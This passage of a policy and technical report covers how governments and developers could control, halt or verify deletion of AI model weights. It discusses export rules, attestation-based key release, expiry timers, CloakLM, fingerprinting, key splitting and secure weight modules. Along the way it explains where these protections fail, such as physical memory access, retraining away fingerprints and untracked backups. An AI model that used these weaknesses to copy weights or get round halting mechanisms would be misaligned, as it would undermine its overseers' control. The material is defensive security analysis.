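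Under the draft, a Chinese developer could serve users worldwide from servers in Shanghai, but would need permission to load a restricted model onto servers in Stockholm. This would be easier to obey than the June order, because a company knows where its servers are but usually doesn't know its users' nationalities. The draft also regulates the transfer of weights, which is the hardest step to reverse, since a developer can cut off a user's access but can't prove that a foreign host deleted the weights. But it wouldn't address Commerce's concern that a foreign user could get a cyberattack out of the model by asking for one.

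| Measure | Copying weights to a data centre abroad | Answering a foreigner from servers at home | A copy that an unwilling company already runs abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce's June letter | Needs a licence | Needs a licence | Mostly out of reach |
| China's draft | Needs a licence if the model is restricted | Allowed | Mostly out of reach |
| Approval before release | Depends on what counts as release | Not until the government approves the model | Out of reach, but few such copies should exist yet |

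Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three major proposals from members of the US Congress, none of which had become law by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions affect third parties.

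The best time to block a model is before its release, when the developer and a few hosts normally have every copy. For a model with public weights, such as *K2-Horizon*, that may be the only time a block is useful.

Approval might not have caught the problem with Fable 5, though. The US government and Britain's AI Security Institute had helped Anthropic test its safeguards in the weeks before the launch, and Amazon's researchers still found a problem afterwards. A regulator would also need a way to halt released models, and would depend on the developer and its hosts to do it, as Commerce did in June. A statute could at least let the regulator halt a model without treating a chat with a foreigner as an export. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

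## Technical means of tying use of the weights to permission

The June order against Fable 5 took effect within hours because Anthropic and every known host cooperated. Engineers are working on ways for a developer to stop an uncooperative host from running weights it already holds. The simplest is for the developer to encrypt the weights before sending them and keep the decryption key. The host can then store and copy the file but can't run it.

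This works only until somebody wants to use the model, because the chips need readable weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide, explains that methods of computing on encrypted data are too immature for large models. D must therefore send the key to a machine that H controls. On an ordinary machine, H could copy the key or the decrypted weights from memory, so D would gain nothing by withholding the key later.

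### Releasing the key only to approved software

Confidential computing tries to close this gap with hardware. The processor sets aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment or enclave, that even the machine's own operating system can't read. H owns the machine but shouldn't be able to see what is inside the enclave. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes the process in twelve steps, which come down to these:

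1. D builds and signs a program that runs the model, encrypts the weights, and tells a key service which programs and machines may receive the key.
2. H starts the program in an enclave. The hardware measures the program, which means that it calculates a short number from the code. Any change to the code produces a different number.
3. The key service sends the enclave a new random number. The hardware puts this number into a report with its measurements of the program, the firmware and the chips, and signs the report.
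4. The key service checks the signature and compares the report with D's list. If everything matches, it sends the key over a connection that only this enclave can read.
5. The program decrypts the weights inside the enclave and begins to answer questions.

The signed report, called an attestation, includes a new random number each time so that H can't reuse an old report from a compliant machine. Under NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities*, the system must withhold the key if anything in the report doesn't match.

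D also needs to know that the approved program won't leak the weights, and customers will want to know the same about their prompts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend letting all of them inspect the source code. They then need to check that the running program came from that code, since whoever compiled it could have added something. One solution is a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the same source code separately and should get an identical program.

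How much power D gets from all this depends on where the key service runs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places:

- H's own key-management service, in an account that belongs to D. This is the most convenient, but an intruder who took over D's administrator account could change the rules and decrypt the weights.
- A server that D controls. D can refuse a key whatever H wants, but has to build the service, defend it and keep it connected.
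- The enclave itself, so that the key never leaves the protected area. This is the hardest to engineer. Security guidelines from the research institute RAND effectively require it for the models whose theft would be most dangerous.

Running its own key server is the best option for a developer that wants to be able to halt the model, but this is less practical when the customer runs the model on its own premises. In a version of NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* for virtual machines, the developer loads its keys and release rules into a key store at the customer's site. The rules still apply, but the developer presumably can't block a particular startup unless the rules already cover that situation.

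### Stopping a copy that is already running

NVIDIA's process ends when the model starts answering. By then the decrypted weights are in memory, so D can no longer stop the model by withholding the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a machine needs to decrypt the weights. This makes the key harder to steal but doesn't stop a copy that is already running.

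To stop a running copy, D would have to build an expiry into the approved program. The program could, for example, erase the key and the weights from memory every 24 hours unless D's server sent a new approval. H couldn't remove the expiry, because an altered program would have a different measurement and so wouldn't receive the key. The program would need a clock that H can't tamper with, and all of D's customers could lose service if D's approval server broke down for a day.

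Customers may refuse an expiry. It would have given Anthropic the power that the Pentagon accused it of having over Claude, and a classified network with no outside connection couldn't reach Anthropic's server. A one-year expiry would bother customers less, but it would be of little use to D in an emergency.

H can still halt the model under any of these arrangements. The Canadian developer Cohere sells Model Vault Encrypted, which runs models in enclaves, and Cohere's *Security Model* warns customers that whoever operates the infrastructure can still stop or restart it. Confidential computing can thus give D and H each a veto over running the model, whereas H alone controls an ordinary readable copy on its machines.

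Attestation also checks which program is running, not what people use it for. If L, the licensee, runs the approved program on approved machines to do something its licence forbids, the key service's check will still pass. D would have to find out some other way and then refuse the next renewal.

Companies already sell this technology for protecting weights. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists Dell and SpaceXAI, which use it on customers' premises, and the speech-software company Deepgram. Because NVIDIA makes the chips, its list is better evidence that the products exist than that they are secure. Most models still run without such protection, according to Jain and colleagues. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes efforts by Microsoft with OpenAI and by Amazon with Anthropic to put the technology into routine use, but calls the gap between demonstrations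 and production systems substantial.

### What the protection costs in speed

Confidential computing slows a model mainly because the machine has to encrypt the data and commands that travel between its chips. Recent measurements of the slowdown vary widely.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same models on a server with eight Nvidia B200 accelerators, with confidential computing on and off. Turning it on reduced the text produced per second by about 1 to 3 percent with well-tuned software and by 30 to 40 percent with standard software.

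The difference comes largely from how the software sends work to the accelerator. Each command took about 12 microseconds longer with protection on. In a synthetic test with about 181 separate commands per step, a protected step took 2.41 times as long as an unprotected one. Bundling the commands together reduced this to 1.04 times. Even with tuning, a large model spread over all eight accelerators lost about 14 percent of its speed when its answers were short, because the accelerators spent more of their time exchanging encrypted data.

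Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, so they have an interest in a low figure, but they also publish unfavorable results. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found a loss of 4 to 8 percent on the older H100 accelerator. At Mozilla, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found larger losses. They report gaps of 17.7 and 21.1 percent for two models, measured against the slower, protected speed. Measured against normal speed, the losses are 15.0 and 17.5 percent. The reported gaps are still useful for planning because they show how much extra hardware a company would need to make up the difference.

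| Accelerator and task | Measured by | Loss of output |
|---|---|---|
| H100, answering | Chrapek and colleagues | 4–8%, less with larger batches and inputs |
| H100, answering | Wang and colleagues | 15.0% and 17.5% |
| B200, answering, tuned software | Asad and Grunseid | About 1–3% |
| B200, answering, standard software | Asad and Grunseid | 30–40% |
| B200, training | Asad and Grunseid | 10–13% |

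Users may notice the delay before an answer begins more than the lost output. In Mozilla's test, this delay grew by 21.8 percent for the smaller model and 27.8 percent for the larger one. *EnclaveX* (2026) found that the overhead on the H200 accelerator is high when the machine handles few requests with short inputs, and falls as batches and inputs grow. A frontier developer with good engineers and busy machines can probably get close to the low figures, but a hospital that installs standard software for a few dozen doctors probably can't.

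### Where the protection ends

None of these speed tests shows that the protection works. Asad and Grunseid assume the security works, and Mozilla's team left Secure Boot, a security feature, turned off.

Researchers also disagree about whether the weights are encrypted in the accelerator's memory. Asad and Grunseid describe them as encrypted, but Jain and colleagues say they stay readable there and the hardware only limits who has access, because encryption would slow every calculation too much. Jain and colleagues have a reason to stress this weakness, since they propose a partial remedy for it, but their account is more specific, and Asad and Grunseid did not test the point. If Jain and colleagues are right, someone with the right equipment and physical access to an accelerator might still recover the weights.

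Cohere does not claim that its product protects against attacks that need deep physical access. That is reasonable for a customer worried about a curious administrator. The gap is more serious if the possible adversary is H itself or the government of the country where H keeps its machines, because either could have years of undisturbed access.

The protected area is also limited. According to Jain and colleagues, it can cover the links between accelerators within a rack but not the ordinary network between racks, and a single machine without the feature breaks the protection for a model spread over many. Even within the protected area, a mistake in the approved program can expose the weights although the program passes every check. Everyone also has to trust the chip makers, because the reliability of the signature on the report depends on the manufacturer's own security.

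### Scrambling the weights

Jain and colleagues propose a partial remedy called CloakLM, software that makes stolen memory hard to interpret. Standard programs store a model's weights in long, orderly blocks, so a thief who copies the raw memory can work out which numbers belong together. CloakLM loads the layers in a random order, scatters their pieces around the memory, and fills the connection to the accelerator with meaningless traffic. The model's own software keeps a map of where everything is.

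CloakLM reports tests on models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. Up to 11 gigabytes of an unprotected model could be rebuilt from copied memory in about eight hours, but with CloakLM running, not even 64 megabytes could be rebuilt in that time. The extra traffic also raised the time needed to copy 48 gigabytes from about 45 seconds to more than eight minutes. The tests found no measurable slowdown in the model's answers, although the model took longer to load.

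These are good results against methods designed for orderly memory, but a thief who knew about CloakLM might develop better methods. Jain and colleagues aim only to make theft harder. They also simulated one of their two attacks because they lacked the hardware to carry it out. CloakLM works only if the operating system and the software that manages the virtual machines are trustworthy, because anyone who controls them can read the map. It therefore helps D against an intruder elsewhere in the data centre, but not against L, which runs the model on its own system.

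Other researchers alter the weights themselves, so that a copied file is less useful without permission:

- *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) describes a method of locking a model so that it reaches full accuracy only with an access key. Authorised users can update the model without needing a new key.
- *Amulet* (2025) is for models on a customer's own device. An enclave decrypts the weights and disguises them, and an ordinary graphics chip then does the heavy calculation with the disguised version.
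- *Tessera* (2026) is a chip design that ties a model's key to one device and one application. The key never enters the memory that the device's other software can read.

Some schemes of this type are much weaker than they look. *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (2025) defines formal tests in which a hypothetical attacker receives the altered weights and tries to recover the originals or run the model at full speed, and some published schemes fail them. One scheme, TaylorMLP, makes the released model up to eight times slower, which would deter a company with many customers more than someone who needs only a few answers.

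### Fingerprints

A fingerprint helps D show that a suspected service is running its model. Before releasing the weights, D trains the model to give particular answers to a set of secret questions. D later asks the service one of those questions. If the service gives the expected answer, that is strong evidence that its model came from D.

*Training AI to be Loyal* (Oh, Tyagi and Viswanath, 2025) combines fingerprints with a system of permissions. A host that downloads a model must get a signed permission for every question it passes to the model. Testers pose as ordinary customers and ask the secret questions. If the model gives a fingerprint answer and the host has no permission for that question, the host can lose money it deposited in advance.

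A host that sees which question exposed it can train the model to stop giving that answer, so each fingerprint works only once and D needs many. Earlier methods could add at most about 100 fingerprints without harming the model. Oh and colleagues, who work for the organisation that developed the system, report adding tens of thousands. In their test, about 4,000 still worked after further training, compared with fewer than 100 for a simpler method that paired English phrases at random.

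The fingerprint doesn't prevent the model from running without permission. The threat of losing a deposit may keep a registered host honest, but it doesn't deter a thief, who hasn't paid one. D also can't query a model that a company uses only internally. Fingerprints are most useful in court, where D may have to prove that a renamed model is its own.

### Splitting the key

In all these systems, one party can still end up with sole control of the key. D can avoid this by splitting the key. In a two-of-three split, D, H and an escrow agent each hold a share, and any two shares are enough to reconstruct it.

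Suppose the key is the number 7. D picks another number at random, say 3, and writes the formula f(x) = 7 + 3x. All the arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. The shares are the values of the formula at 1, 2 and 3:

- D gets f(1) = 7 + 3 = 10.
- H gets f(2) = 7 + 6 = 13, which leaves 2.
- The escrow agent gets f(3) = 7 + 9 = 16, which leaves 5.

The formula describes a straight line, and the key is its value at x = 0. Two points determine a line. If D and H combine their shares, the line goes from 10 to 2 in one step, a change of −8, which is 3 modulo 11. They go back one step from D's share to get the key, 10 − 3 = 7. H and the agent also find a step of 3, and go back two steps from H's share to get 2 − 6 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11. D's and the agent's shares are two steps apart and differ by −5, or 6 modulo 11, so each step is 3 and the key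 is again 7.

One share alone reveals nothing about the key. D knows that the line passes through 10 at x = 1, but each of the eleven possible keys gives exactly one line through that point. Real keys are far too large to guess, but the method is the same. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published it in 1979.

With this split, starting the model takes any two of the three parties, so H and the escrow agent could run it against D's wishes. This is useful if D has gone bankrupt and its customers still need the service, but dangerous if D has just found a serious flaw in the model.

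D could require all three shares instead. It could pick two shares at random, say 4 for itself and 9 for H, and then give the agent 5, because 4 + 9 + 5 = 18, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 11. Any two of these shares reveal nothing about the key. Each holder now has a veto, but if one loses its share, the encrypted file becomes useless to everyone.

| Event | Two of three | Three of three |
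|---|---|---|
| D refuses to start the model | H and the agent can start it | It stays off |
| H refuses | D and the agent can start it on other machines, if they have the file | It stays off |
| One share is lost | The other two still work | Nobody can decrypt the file |
| A thief gets one share | Needs one more | Needs two more |

The shares control only the decryption of the file. Once two holders have reconstructed the key on an ordinary computer, either can keep it and decrypt the file again without the other's permission. To prevent this, each holder should send its share only to an enclave whose attestation it has checked. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) applies a similar idea to two parties with separate secrets. A model owner and a client each approve the cloud machine before releasing anything to it.

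Even then, the split restrains D only if D has no other copy. D trained the model and normally has the unencrypted weights, so it can run the model elsewhere without the other two. Pattern Labs and Anthropic discuss training very dangerous models inside an enclave, so that even the developer never has direct access to the weights, but they leave the design of such a system to others.

### Secure weight modules

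Engineers have built and tested confidential computing, CloakLM and fingerprinting, at least as prototypes. The secure weight module is still a proposal. Gekker and colleagues describe it as a sealed device that would store the weights and do all the calculations inside. It would accept questions and return answers, but would have no command for reading out the weights.

An enclave shares a processor with a lot of other software, and a fault in any of dozens of components can expose the weights. The module would have no operating system. Its memory would contain a store for the weights, which could be written only once, and a separate area for questions and answers. Another circuit would monitor for any operation the module isn't supposed to perform. Because the module would do so little, engineers might be able to prove mathematically that parts of its design are secure, which is probably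 impractical for an ordinary accelerator.

Gekker and colleagues suggest aiming for a slowdown of less than 10 percent, though no device exists yet to measure. They think a complete module is probably several years from production. Leading firms estimate that developing protection against physical attack by the most capable states would alone take 18 months to four years. Similar sealed devices already protect cryptographic keys, but they contain fairly simple chips, and this module would need something close to a full accelerator.

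A ranking based on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts placed the idea eighth in importance and confidential computing fourth. Several of the authors work for Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, which sells security assessments to AI developers. RAND had independent reviewers check the work for bias.

A working module would make a copy of a model much more like a car. H could keep the copy in its building and use it but not duplicate it, and would no longer have the model after giving it back. H could still train a different model on the model's answers, which Gekker and colleagues consider an unsolved problem.

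### Joint custody by several states or firms

Several governments or rival companies could use the same tools to control a model together. Gekker and colleagues mention this briefly as a use for secure weight modules, which could let countries check each other's promises about where a model runs and who has access to it. Nobody is known to have tried it with a frontier model.

The choice of threshold would be political as well as technical. Suppose five governments each hold a share and any three can start the model. Two that object can't stop the other three from starting it. In general, if starting the model takes k of n shares, n − k + 1 holders must refuse to block it. Requiring all five shares would give every government a veto, which any of them could use to bargain over something else.

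The shares also don't change where the machines are, so the host country can cut the power whatever the others decide. That gives it a veto over continued use, even if it can't start the model by itself. The partners could put modules in several countries so that no one government could take the service away from the rest, but more sites also mean more risk of theft.

They would also have to agree on who makes the chips. In present enclaves, the manufacturer by default controls the keys used to authenticate the hardware, and Gekker and colleagues think secure weight modules may need a different arrangement. China would have little reason to accept an attestation that requires trusting Intel and Nvidia, and the United States would presumably have as little reason to accept one that requires trusting a Chinese chipmaker. Rival American companies that already buy from Nvidia should find it easier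 to agree.

Joint custody is more convincing if it starts before training. If one partner trains the model and only then shares the key, the others have to trust that it kept no copy.

### Why nobody can prove that every copy is gone

Destroying the key is the closest engineers can come to deleting every copy of a model. If every copy that left D was encrypted with the same key, and only enclaves ever held that key, erasing it makes all those copies useless, including any that D doesn't know about. D can also see from the key service's records each time a machine received the key. A judge who had ordered a company to delete a model would have far better evidence that it was done than a sworn statement.

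But this evidence covers only copies made after encryption. Unless D trained the model in an enclave, the weights existed in readable form beforehand. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend destroying the readable version once the encrypted one is ready, and warn that insecure backups could undo the protection.

Attestation can't find a forgotten backup. A signed report can show that one machine, at one moment, is running a program that erases its key, but a drive in storage doesn't produce reports. Copying also leaves no trace, so D can't tell whether such a drive exists. Secure weight modules would have the same problem, because someone has to load the weights from another machine, and the file there could still exist after D has crushed the module.
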